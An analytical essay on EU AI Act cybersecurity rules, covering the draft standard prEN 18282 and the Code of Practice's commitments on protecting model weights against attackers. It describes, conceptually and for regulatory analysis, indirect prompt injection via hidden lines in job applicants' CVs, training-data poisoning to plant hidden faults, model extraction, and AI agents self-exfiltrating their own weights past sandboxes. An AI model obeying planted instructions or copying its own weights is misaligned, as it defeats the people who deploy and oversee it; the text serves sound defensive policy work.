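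The draft reduces some of the ambiguities in Article 15(5). That paragraph mentions only technical solutions, but the draft covers "organizational and technical solutions" and its definition of a control includes organisational ones, so having a recruiter review rejections would count. The recommended organisational controls are listed in an informative annex, though, so a provider can ignore them and still comply. The Act doesn't define "model flaws", but the draft gives the term a full row of the grid and a kind of test that seems to correspond to it, called "Model or algorithm exploitation testing". That name suggests a weakness that somebody exploits, which would exclude ordinary malfunctions from the cybersecurity standard.

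The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than the Act, where it means manipulating the training data set. The draft also includes poisoning the data that a system uses while it is running, such as documents it retrieves. If the CV ranker looks up employers in an online company directory, someone who plants a false entry there is poisoning its data, even though the model never trains on the directory.

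### Where the draft puts prompt injection

Prompt injection doesn't appear in Article 15, but the draft defines a direct and an indirect form and calls both attacks. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system crafted input containing instructions, to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker embeds the instructions in data that the system processes later, such as documents, web content or retrieved information. A provider following the draft could hardly argue that hidden instructions fall outside its security duties because the system was only following them.

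The line hidden in a CV fits the indirect definition, because it arrives inside a document and the recruiter using the system doesn't know about it. It could also be called direct, since the applicant submits it through the channel meant for applicants. The distinction matters less because the draft treats both forms as attacks. It is less clear which part of clause 10 governs the defence. The hidden line alters the system's correct behaviour on a specific input, which fits the draft's definition of model evasion, but it also resembles the poisoning of data used while the system is running.

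Prompt injection probably falls under clause 10.6, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)", where LLMs are large language models. This clause is outside the grid and is not divided into the five functions. It takes up about a page, while the listed attacks get some eleven pages. A provider whose main problem is prompt injection may therefore find less detailed guidance than one worried about poisoned training data. The imbalance follows from the Act, whose list predates widespread concern about hidden instructions, but it is unsuitable for products like the CV ranker, where planting a hidden instruction is probably the easiest attack.

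It is again less clear whether the standard covers a recruiter who tries to make the employer's own assistant ignore its safeguards. The definition of direct prompt injection refers to "an attacker", which could include the recruiter, but the general definition of cybersecurity for AI systems, which the draft takes from recital 76, refers to "malicious third parties". On that wording, the standard would not cover attacks by staff unless they count as foreseeable misuse, which the introduction says the provider should take into account.

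### Testing the measures and documenting them

Clause 11 requires the provider to check that its measures work. It covers tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and tests of whether an attacker can exploit the model or algorithm. It also covers composite and red-team testing, in which testers behave like attackers and may combine several methods. For the CV ranker, a red team might use an employer account to discover which phrases raise a score, then hide those phrases in a batch of CVs. Testing the account and the CVs separately could miss this attack. Prompt injection has no test heading of its own, so tests for it would presumably come under adversarial testing or red-teaming.

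The draft's headings are most detailed on adversarial testing. The provider identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and makes assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those assumptions can change the result completely. An applicant with no access to the ranker has to guess which wording works and rarely learns whether it did. Someone with a copy of the model can try a million variations and submit only the best one. If the software house built its ranker on a freely downloadable model, it should assume that attackers can study that model in this way. Stolen weights would also give attackers a copy, so weight theft affects the tests even if the standard doesn't cover preventing it.

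The clause also covers "life cycle triggers", which are events that call for testing. A change of the underlying model would be an obvious example, because a filter tuned to the old model may fail with the new one. Clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. According to its scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. But it applies to every kind of high-risk system, from exam marking to medical imaging, and a single threshold could hardly suit them all. If providers set their own thresholds under this clause, an authority that disagrees will have to dispute the threshold as well as the test result.

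Clause 12 asks the provider to document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and tests, as well as the content of the instructions for use. For the CV ranker, those instructions might warn the employer not to switch off the filter that removes invisible text. An authority can use the documentation to check the provider's reasoning and challenge it, for example if the provider dismissed hidden instructions as improbable.

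### Why a stolen weights file appears to fall outside

The draft's largest limit is that it leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which it defines as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity". According to the introduction, conventional requirements for the infrastructure supporting AI systems still apply but are outside the draft's scope. DIN gives the same limit in its summary of the project. Other standards and laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act, therefore cover access rights on servers, software patches and staff logins.

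Suppose a competitor wants the CV ranker's model. It could open an employer account, upload tens of thousands of invented CVs, record the scores and train a copy on them. The draft calls this model extraction and includes it among confidentiality attacks, which it defines as attacks that compromise the confidentiality of an AI system, for instance by extracting training data, model parameters or system prompts. The competitor could also get a better copy by buying an engineer's password and downloading the weights file. This theft appears to be outside the standard, because a note to the definition states that confidentiality attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", and copying a file involves none of these in the ordinary sense.

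Some passages in the draft support a broader reading, but the note's exclusion should prevail because it is more specific. The draft's general definition of an attack, taken from an international information security standard, includes attempts to steal an asset. Without the note, the main definition of a confidentiality attack would also cover a stolen weights file. According to another note, risks can arise from vulnerabilities in the supporting infrastructure. But these passages describe what can go wrong with an AI system, and the introduction expressly limits the draft to the AI-specific part of that.

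A case between the two is harder to classify. Suppose the server through which customers query the ranker has a programming error, and a malformed request makes it return pieces of the weights file. The attacker has used an interface, as the note requires. But the same error would leak the files of a program that contains no AI, so the vulnerability is conventional by the replacement test that Nolte and colleagues propose. Clause 7.3, which sets the scope of AI-specific vulnerabilities, may settle such cases. Until the final text does so, a careful provider would take responsibility for the error as both a conventional and an AI-specific vulnerability.

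Working Group 5 had good reasons to limit the standard to AI-specific security. Article 15(5) lists AI-specific vulnerabilities, information security already has its own standards, and repeating them would have further delayed a late document. But the limit is a problem for providers who mistake the standard for a complete security plan. The standard has no normative references, so it does not oblige a provider to apply any other standard, and it only recommends including AI in an organisation's information security management system. A small software company could follow every binding clause and still store its model behind a shared password.

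This also limits the presumption of conformity that would follow citation, since the draft's stated objective is to support Article 15(5). Annex ZA sets out how the draft's clauses relate to the Act. A provider whose weights leaked through a badly protected server could not use the presumption to show that its server security was appropriate. It would need other evidence, such as an audit against a general information security standard.

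### The drafts on risk management and on accuracy and robustness

prEN 18282 does not create a separate risk management system. Its results feed into the provider's overall process, which is the subject of another draft, prEN 18228. The committee finished that draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over a system's whole life cycle, with explicit attention to vulnerable people, and sets out methods for deciding whether the provider's measures bring them down to an acceptable level. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both drafts as still under development in July 2026.

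The two drafts would divide the work on the hidden instruction roughly like this. Under prEN 18282, the software house would establish how an applicant could manipulate the ranking, how likely that is and which technical measures help. Under prEN 18228, it would weigh the manipulation's effect on other applicants, alongside risks that involve no attacker, such as a ranking that disadvantages older people. The same measure can serve both purposes. Recruiter review, for example, limits the damage from a hidden instruction and may also catch an unfair rejection.

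A third draft covers accuracy and robustness, the other half of Article 15. It would apply to a CV converter that drops a column, while prEN 18282 would apply to one that passes on an applicant's white text. The committee has kept the Act's division between accidental and deliberate failures, and the definition of cybersecurity it chose from recital 76 fits that division. An engineer would probably test the converter for both problems together and report the results under two standards.

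JTC 21 is preparing a technical report to explain how these documents fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will be informative and will give no presumption of conformity. The software house will still have to work out which standard covers which fault.

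## How does the Code of Practice protect model weights?

The draft standard for high-risk systems appears not to cover the theft of a weights file from a badly protected server. The AI Act and the Code of Practice address it directly for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter commit to 25 security objectives. Most of these would suit any firm with valuable files, but a few address problems that only AI developers have, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server.

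### The duty in Article 55 and recital 115

Article 55(1)(d), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It doesn't list specific attacks or refer to "unauthorised third parties", the phrase that makes Article 15(5) hard to apply to a firm's own staff. Its wording therefore easily covers an employee who steals the weights. The duty also covers the buildings and machines that hold the model. The European Union's 2026 amendment left the article unchanged.

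*Recital 115*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, lists accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft as threats that providers should consider. An engineer could leak the weights by accident by putting them in a publicly readable folder, or make an unauthorised release by posting them online out of conviction. Circumvention mostly means jailbreaking, which the Code covers separately in Commitment 5.

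The recital also suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Algorithms matter because a rival who learns how a laboratory trains its models may not need the weights.

Article 15 treats accidents as a robustness issue and attacks as a cybersecurity issue. Recital 115, however, includes accidental leakage under cybersecurity, so a provider's cybersecurity must also guard against its own mistakes. Nolte and colleagues nevertheless find no robustness duty for general-purpose models. Article 55 does not require a model to keep performing well when, for example, its users start writing in a style that was rare in its training data.

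Nolte and colleagues also infer that "cyberattacks" in the recital include the attacks in Article 15(5), such as data poisoning. That seems right, because the word is general. But the recital concerns systemic risks, so the duty would probably not cover data poisoning that only made a model recommend one brand of shoes too often.

### "Adequate" and "appropriate"

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, while Article 55(1)(d) requires an "adequate" level for general-purpose models with systemic risk. If the words mean different things, the companies with the most powerful models may have the lighter duty. Nolte and colleagues give arguments for and against reading them differently.

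The argument that the two terms differ relies on their dictionary definitions. "Adequate" means good enough for a purpose, while "appropriate" means right for a particular situation. An adequate level would then be a minimum, with the appropriate level somewhere above it. Nolte and colleagues see a possible reason for holding general-purpose models to the lower standard. These models do many tasks in many settings, so their specific risks are hard to identify. High-risk systems usually work in narrower contexts, so their providers can assess the risks more precisely and the law can require more.

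The case for a single standard rests partly on recital 115, which uses both words in the same sentence. It also rests on translations of the Act that use one word in both articles: *approprié* in French, *adecuado* in Spanish, *angemessen* in German and *adeguato* in Italian.

The translations are better evidence than the sentence in the recital, where "adequate" describes technical solutions rather than the overall level of protection. All official language versions of an EU law have equal authority, and when they diverge the Court of Justice looks to the law's purpose and structure. A rule that required less security for a model with systemic risk than for exam-marking software would serve that purpose badly.

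Even if the two words mean the same thing, the duties can differ greatly in practice, because providers measure their security against different risks. A maker of exam-marking software considers what an attacker could do to students' results, while an AI laboratory considers what attackers anywhere in the world could do with its model.

Signatories of the Code would gain little from arguing that "adequate" sets a low bar. Although Commitment 6 repeats the word, Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" security measures, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. According to the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, meaning the forefront of research and technology, beyond what most providers accept as best practice.

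### What signatories commit to

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). CSET considers the Code a useful sign of how much rigour the Commission might expect even from companies that don't sign it.

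In Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories agree to protect their models and physical infrastructure so that the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft remain acceptable. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A stolen model run without its filters could make the weapons and cyberattack risks much worse.

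Protection of model weights starts during development, before Article 55 applies, and ends only when the provider makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. A retired model on a backup disk therefore still needs protection. Commitment 6 exempts models that are less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights.

The commitment also covers versions that customers never see. To measure a model's full abilities, developers often keep a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. This would be the best version to steal. Yet under Measure 3.5, signatories must give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed the process. They can provide access over the internet, on their own premises or on hardware that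 they supply. Evaluators who test a model before release must have suitable information security. Each outside tester still gives thieves another way to reach a dangerous model, and signatories have to weigh that risk against what they learn from the tests.

Signatories choose their measures to meet a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers they intend to stop. The measures in Appendix 4 are a minimum, and a signatory has to add others if these aren't enough to meet the goal.

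Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with at least one concrete measure. For example, a policy on removable media serves the objective of reducing the risk from portable devices. Measure 6.2 allows signatories to replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but not to drop the objective. A laboratory could disable the USB ports on its computers instead of adopting that policy. Signatories may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable, so a model in the first weeks of training may need less protection than the finished one.

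### Ordinary security and the weights file

Appendix 4.1 covers security measures that any large company needs. To keep intruders off their networks, signatories enforce strong passwords, restrict shared accounts and use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The appendix also lists 802.1X, a standard that makes devices identify themselves before joining the network, and zero trust architecture, in which the network checks every request, even from users already inside it. Wireless networks need the same protection as wired ones, and guests get a separate network.

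Signatories also filter email for suspicious links and attachments, because attackers often trick employees into giving away a password. They set rules for removable media, which can introduce malware or be used to steal files, and they regularly install software updates to fix known vulnerabilities. These are conventional cybersecurity measures, which the draft standard for Article 15 leaves to other rules.

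Appendix 4.2 protects "unreleased model parameters" (weights), but the glossary does not define "unreleased". The term is best read as covering weights until the public can download them, because Commitment 6 requires protection until then or until the provider deletes them. If it covered only models not yet on the market, the appendix would leave out the weights behind a popular chatbot.

Signatories keep a secure registry of every device and location that stores the weights, because they can't protect a copy they have forgotten about, such as one on an old test server. Access controls on these devices raise an alert if somebody copies weights to a device the signatory doesn't manage, such as a personal laptop.

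Encryption makes the weights unreadable without a key, both in storage and in transit between machines. The appendix specifies at least 256-bit security, meaning an attacker would need roughly 2^256 attempts to break it, far more than any computer could make. Stealing the key is much easier, so signatories store it in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that resists attempts to read out its contents. Servers decrypt the weights only into non-persistent memory, which empties when the power goes off, so no readable copy stays on a disk.

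Weights are hardest to protect while the model is running, because processors normally work on unencrypted data. Anyone who controls the machine, including an administrator at a cloud company, might copy them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware that the machine's operating system cannot read. Before the weights enter it, the hardware produces a signed record of the software running inside, a step called attestation. If the record doesn't match what the laboratory expects, the laboratory can withhold the decryption key.

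Thieves can also steal model weights by entering the places where they are stored. Signatories therefore commit to admitting only necessary staff to data centres and other sensitive sites, and to inspecting those sites regularly for unauthorised people or devices.

The entries on encryption and confidential computing contain the words "as appropriate". A signatory that finds confidential computing too slow or expensive might argue that it complies with the appendix without using the technique or a substitute. But the objective of preventing unauthorised access to weights during use has no such qualification, so the AI Office could still ask how the signatory achieves it.

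### Access to a running model

Engineers and software need some access to the weights to run and improve a model, and Appendix 4.3 covers the interfaces that provide it. Signatories authorise only the people and programs that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication and review the permissions at least every six months. They also have a security team look for vulnerabilities in each interface, or run automated checks that match the strictest they use for other sensitive code.

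Signatories also "harden" the interfaces, for example with output rate limits, which cap how much data can leave in a given time. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte weights file in about 17 minutes. If the interface sends at most 100 megabytes an hour, the copy would take more than a year, which gives the security team time to notice the theft.

Capping outbound traffic works best on the interfaces that engineers use. A chatbot that gives a billion two-kilobyte answers a day sends out two terabytes, so a cap on its total traffic would do little against a thief who hid pieces of the weights file among the answers. The appendix therefore also limits how many people have access through interfaces without such restrictions.

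Rate limits also slow down attackers who copy a model by querying it. Commitment 6 probably doesn't cover this attack, because the glossary defines exfiltration of weights as access to them, or their transfer, "from their secure storage", and these attackers don't access that storage. The term "model theft" is undefined and might be broader. The draft standard for Article 15 does cover this kind of copying.

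### Insiders, including the model

An employee who needs the weights for work can pass every access check. The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and spies who have taken a job at the company. It also includes accidental leakage, which recital 115 mentions but Commitment 6 does not. Under Appendix 4.4, signatories run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that ability. They also train staff to recognise and report insider threats.

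AI models also count as possible insiders. Developers use models as agents that write and run code on company machines, and an agent with enough access could copy its own weights to a server elsewhere. The Code calls this self-exfiltration. To prevent it, signatories run models in sandboxes, closed environments that keep a program away from the rest of the system. One kind of sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. A program that damages the simulated computer should not be able to reach the real machine's files.

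Sandboxes also help against application-layer attacks, though the appendix mentions only the model's own escape or sabotage. If a web page with hidden instructions gets a coding agent to run harmful code, the sandbox contains the damage in the same way.

The appendix also requires signatories to check training data for signs of tampering, which has little to do with theft. An employee could give a model a hidden fault by adding a few thousand doctored documents to the data, without stealing any weights. The appendix therefore goes further than Commitment 6, which it implements and which mentions only release, access and theft. The check could also catch outsiders who plant text on websites where the laboratory collects data. It takes up only one line, far less than the draft standard for Article 15 devotes to data poisoning.

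### Testing the defences

Appendix 4.5 covers evidence that the security measures work. Signatories frequently red-team their networks and buildings, rather than the model. Staff undergo periodic integrity tests. The appendix gives no examples, but a test might involve a fake offer of money for a password.

Signatories also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, on public-facing endpoints. Endpoints are the addresses where a server accepts requests, and both customers and people trying to jailbreak the model reach it through them. A researcher looking for a way to the weights may therefore find a weakness in the application instead. The appendix does not require the company to pay for a successful jailbreak, because the bounties are meant to check the integrity of network software.

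To catch attackers who get in anyway, signatories install monitoring tools on all their networks and devices. Endpoint detection and response software watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour, such as a program that suddenly reads thousands of files. An intrusion detection system looks for signs of an attack, often in network traffic. A security team follows up the alerts and handles the response and recovery. Signatories also provide a secure channel for outsiders to report problems.

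Signatories need independent external security reviews only if their internal expertise is inadequate, and they judge that themselves. The Code is stricter about evaluations of a model's dangerous abilities. Appendix 3.5 requires independent testers unless the model is similar to one already assessed as safe, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A company that is confident in its own security team can therefore avoid outside review of its servers more easily than outside testing of its model. This is a weakness because a team that has missed a vulnerability is poorly placed to judge its own expertise.

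### How security affects the decision to release

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how it manages systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework defines risk tiers based on what a model can do and outlines the safety and security measures for each tier. For example, a signatory might place a model in a higher tier if the model substantially helps someone trying to make a pathogen, and require confidential computing on all servers from that tier onwards. The signatory must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier, which matters for security because equipping a data centre takes time. It sends the unredacted Framework to the AI Office within five business days of final approval.

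Before a release, the signatory applies these criteria to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment and for mitigations that fail. If the signatory considers a model acceptable because it is unlikely to be stolen, the margin has to reflect the chance of theft.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing it, strengthening their safety or security measures, and assessing the risks again. Poor weight security can therefore block a release or even further training. Withdrawing a model does little to prevent theft because its weights are still on the company's servers, so the company has to improve its security or delete the weights.

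CSET points out that companies set their own limits. They have to do so in advance, however, which makes the limits harder to relax just before a launch. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a company may want to advance its models because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office told signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Without such restrictions, a company could use a competitor's poor security as a reason to postpone its own security work.

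For each model, the signatory also sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory uses the report to state the Security Goal, describe all its security measures and explain how they meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or guidance, such as a report on securing model weights from RAND, an American research organisation. The signatory must justify any replacement for a listed measure, describe the new security measures it plans for versions it expects to develop over the next six months, and attach any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows.

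The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable but need not describe the security measures. The Office might therefore not see how a company protects its weights until three weeks after launch. Companies generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

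The public sees much less, because Signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their security. CSET criticises the limited disclosure because it reduces outside scrutiny. This criticism is stronger for test results than for security measures, since a full account of how a laboratory protects its weights would also help someone trying to steal them. But a company could publish its Security Goal, or the fact that an independent firm had reviewed its defences, without revealing much.

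## How strong an attacker must weight protection withstand?

Under Measure 6.1 of the European Commission's Code, each signatory sets its own Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to protect against. These must include outside attackers who don't act for a state ("non-state external threats"), insiders and "other expected threat actors". Under the glossary, any list that follows the word "including" is a minimum, so a laboratory that planned only for outside hackers would not meet the measure. The signatory must also take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

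### Ten professionals, several months and a million euros

The glossary describes the outside attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

Over five months, a million euros would pay ten people EUR 20,000 a month each and leave nothing for equipment or bribes. But the limit applies only to spending on the operation itself, so it is looser for attackers who already have the tools they need. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates that a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A group that already has such a flaw from an earlier job can use it again for very little.

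The drafters took this standard almost word for word from the same report. RAND sorts attacks into five categories by the people, time, money and access behind them. Its third category also assumes ten professionals working for several months without prior access, with a budget of up to $1 million. The drafters changed the currency and excluded state attackers. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection that would probably stop the matching category of attack.

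| RAND level | Attackers | People and time | Maximum budget | Place in a Security Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Below the minimum |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Below the minimum |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | The minimum |
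| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Only if the signatory expects them |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Only if the signatory expects them |

RAND put insiders in the third category with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though a disgruntled researcher has far less skill and money. Some defences also work against both, because an outsider with a stolen login looks like an employee. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A company with only SL2 protection would therefore fall short of the Code's minimum.

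The attackers match RAND's SL3, but the measures in Appendix 4 don't match RAND's list for that level. RAND's SL3 includes two independent layers of security and attacks by an elite external test team, and the appendix requires neither. The appendix does include confidential computing and integrity tests for staff, which RAND reserves for SL4. A signatory could therefore adopt every listed measure and still be vulnerable to the ten professionals. The most direct test would be to hire ten such people, give them several months and a million euros, and see whether they reach the weights. The Code requires frequent red-teaming, but not on that scale.

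### Where state attackers come in

RAND asked experts how likely each of 38 methods was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. Their estimates show how much stronger a state is than the Code's ten professionals. For a method that relies on a large stock of "zero-days", software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, the estimated chance of success is 20–40% for the third category of attacker, 60–80% for the fourth and over 80% for the fifth. For placing an agent in a job at the company, the estimates for the same three categories are at most 20%, 40–60% and over 80%. These are rough averages, and the experts disagreed much more about states than about criminals.

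Measure 6.1 does not mention states, so a Security Goal covers them only as "other expected threat actors". The Code does not define "expected". A signatory that has never detected a government's hackers on its network would have a weak case for not expecting any. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists sophisticated nation-state hackers among the threats that AI systems already face. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to explain why no government would want it. But Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require the company to tell the AI Office why it left an attacker out.

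The minimum covers some state activity. The glossary's definition of insider threats is not limited to people acting for private interests, so it includes a researcher who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. A small government team with the same budget and skills as a crime syndicate would also face the same defences as the syndicate. The minimum does not cover attacks on the scale of SL4 and SL5.

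There was good reason not to require every signatory to close that gap, because a rule demanding SL5 would have put all of them in breach on the first day. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts also disagreed about what the top levels need. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), still finds that the two highest levels might need government support, in this case for protecting research secrets.

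SL4 is harder to dismiss, since RAND did not call it impossible. It would reduce convenience and productivity further, and it would require security based on specialised hardware, so companies may have to change how they set up their data centres. Companies that expect to need SL4 for a future model would have to start early.

AI may also make this standard outdated. Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. If the ten professionals were read as a headcount, one person directing AI agents that did the work of ten would fall below the minimum. The words "roughly comparable to" allow a better reading, based on the operation's capability. Recital (i) of the Code's safety chapter supports this reading, because under it signatories are to interpret the text by its purpose of reducing systemic risk.

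### How the named level disappeared

An earlier version of the Code named a RAND security level. Commitment II.7 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have required signatories to withstand "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including human and AI insiders, and to meet at least "the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". It also called for higher goals, such as SL4 and SL5, and left the details to the measures beneath it.

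The final Code of July 2025 does not use RAND's security levels and mentions RAND's report only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance. The drafters replaced "SL3" with a description of the people SL3 should stop, so the outside attacker is about as strong as before. Under the third draft, the AI Office could have compared a signatory's defences with RAND's list of SL3 measures and asked about each difference. Now it has to judge whether those defences would defeat a hypothetical team. The final text also does not name a next step above the minimum, so any pressure to go further comes from the word "expected" and the signatory's own forecasts of its models' capabilities.

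During the drafting, companies complained that the Code asked too much. In February 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called its requirements unworkable and technically unfeasible. His complaint was about the Code in general. For the security commitment, it is convincing at SL5, which RAND thought unachievable, but much less so at SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who based their own five levels on the same scale, consider the third achievable within recognisable corporate structures.

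A related objection is that a fixed level is too prescriptive. RAND offers some support for this, since it did not intend its levels as a standard or a compliance regime, expected to correct them over time, and warned that overly prescriptive frameworks can distract an organisation from its own security needs. But RAND also gives the main counterargument, which is that without shared reference points, companies can reach very different ideas of robust security. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but a stolen model could harm people who had no say in the decision.

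The drafters' stated principles support this counterargument. In the third draft, the chairs wrote that measures should be specific enough for providers to understand how to meet them, and that the Code should recognise less burdensome methods that achieve equal or better safety. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defended the Code as a whole by comparing AI models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying each car model built with them. The comparison applies well to weight protection, because a customer who builds on a laboratory's model can't secure the laboratory's servers.

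The compromise fixes the minimum attacker and the security objectives but lets a company replace the listed measures. That flexibility is defensible, since "or equivalent" in the third draft already allowed other routes to SL3. Dropping the explicit call for higher levels is harder to justify. The drafters could have kept it without demanding SL5 at once, for example by requiring a plan and a date from companies whose models would interest a government.

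The drafters also narrowed what signatories protect. The earlier Commitment II.7 covered weights and "associated assets", meaning information critical to training, such as algorithmic insights, training data and code. Commitment 6 covers models and their physical infrastructure. The glossary's definition of exfiltration still includes "associated assets", but the measures in Appendix 4 mostly concern the weights.

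The omission matters because, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But these methods are far harder to protect than a weights file of several terabytes, since an employee can give one away in a conversation. RAND left them out of its 2024 report partly for this reason. Since recital 115 mentions algorithms and data sets, a signatory that protected only its weights could still face questions under Article 55.

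### Models weaker than a downloadable one

Commitment 6 exempts models that are less capable than a downloadable one because a thief who wants help with a cyberattack gains little by stealing a weaker model when a better one is free. RAND likewise sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. The exemption also saves money for smaller companies and for larger ones with old models that open competitors have overtaken.

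Deciding which model is weaker is difficult because a model can be worse than an open one at mathematics and programming but better at planning experiments with viruses. Commitment 6 does not say whether to compare models overall or skill by skill. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example document from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses almost the same wording and is ambiguous in the same way. Since the Code is about systemic risk, a signatory should claim the exemption only if an open model is at least as capable at everything that could cause such a risk.

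The company must also compare individual versions, because "model" in this comparison means a single model version, according to the glossary. If a product is weaker than an open model but its helpful-only version is stronger, the helpful-only version still needs protection.

The exemption leaves some harms uncovered even when the comparison is correct, because it removes the whole commitment, including the duty to check training data for tampering. An employee who plants a hidden fault in a weaker model with millions of users can harm them however good the free alternatives are. A thief might also want that model's weights to prepare attacks on the public service that runs it, and a better open model would be less useful for that.

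The wording also does not require the developer to have published the open model voluntarily. If thieves posted a leading model's weights online, they would be publicly available for download, and every weaker model would arguably become exempt. This is plausible, since RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Exempting weaker models makes sense with respect to misuse, because nobody can recall the leaked model, but it would mean that one company's failure lowers the security required of its competitors.

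Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for every general-purpose model with systemic risk, with no exemption for models that a downloadable model outperforms. A signatory that relies on the Code's exemption for such models therefore follows the Code but may still have to show that it complies with the Act, because adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. It could reasonably argue that a low level of security is adequate where theft would add little risk. That argument is weak for sabotage, so a careful company would keep its protections against tampering.

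### What companies say they can withstand

*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared the third draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies, which suggested that the drafters had mostly built on existing practice. The comparison was not meant to assess whether companies complied, and it is now mainly of historical interest because the final Code has different commitments and no RAND level.

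Companies that published frameworks in 2025 differ on which attackers they intend to stop. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aimed to protect its most capable models against crime groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company with novel methods, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. The first exclusion is compatible with the Code's minimum, but the second isn't, because the Code's definition of insider threats includes senior researchers.

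The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly equal to RAND's SL2 for models that could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties, and to SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research. The minimum that the Code set five months later is higher than SL2, so a Security Goal for the first group of models would need to be stricter. Both companies have since revised their documents.

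xAI described its position in a single claim. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it wrote that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. This roughly covers the Code's outside attacker, although "motivated" says nothing about skill or budget.

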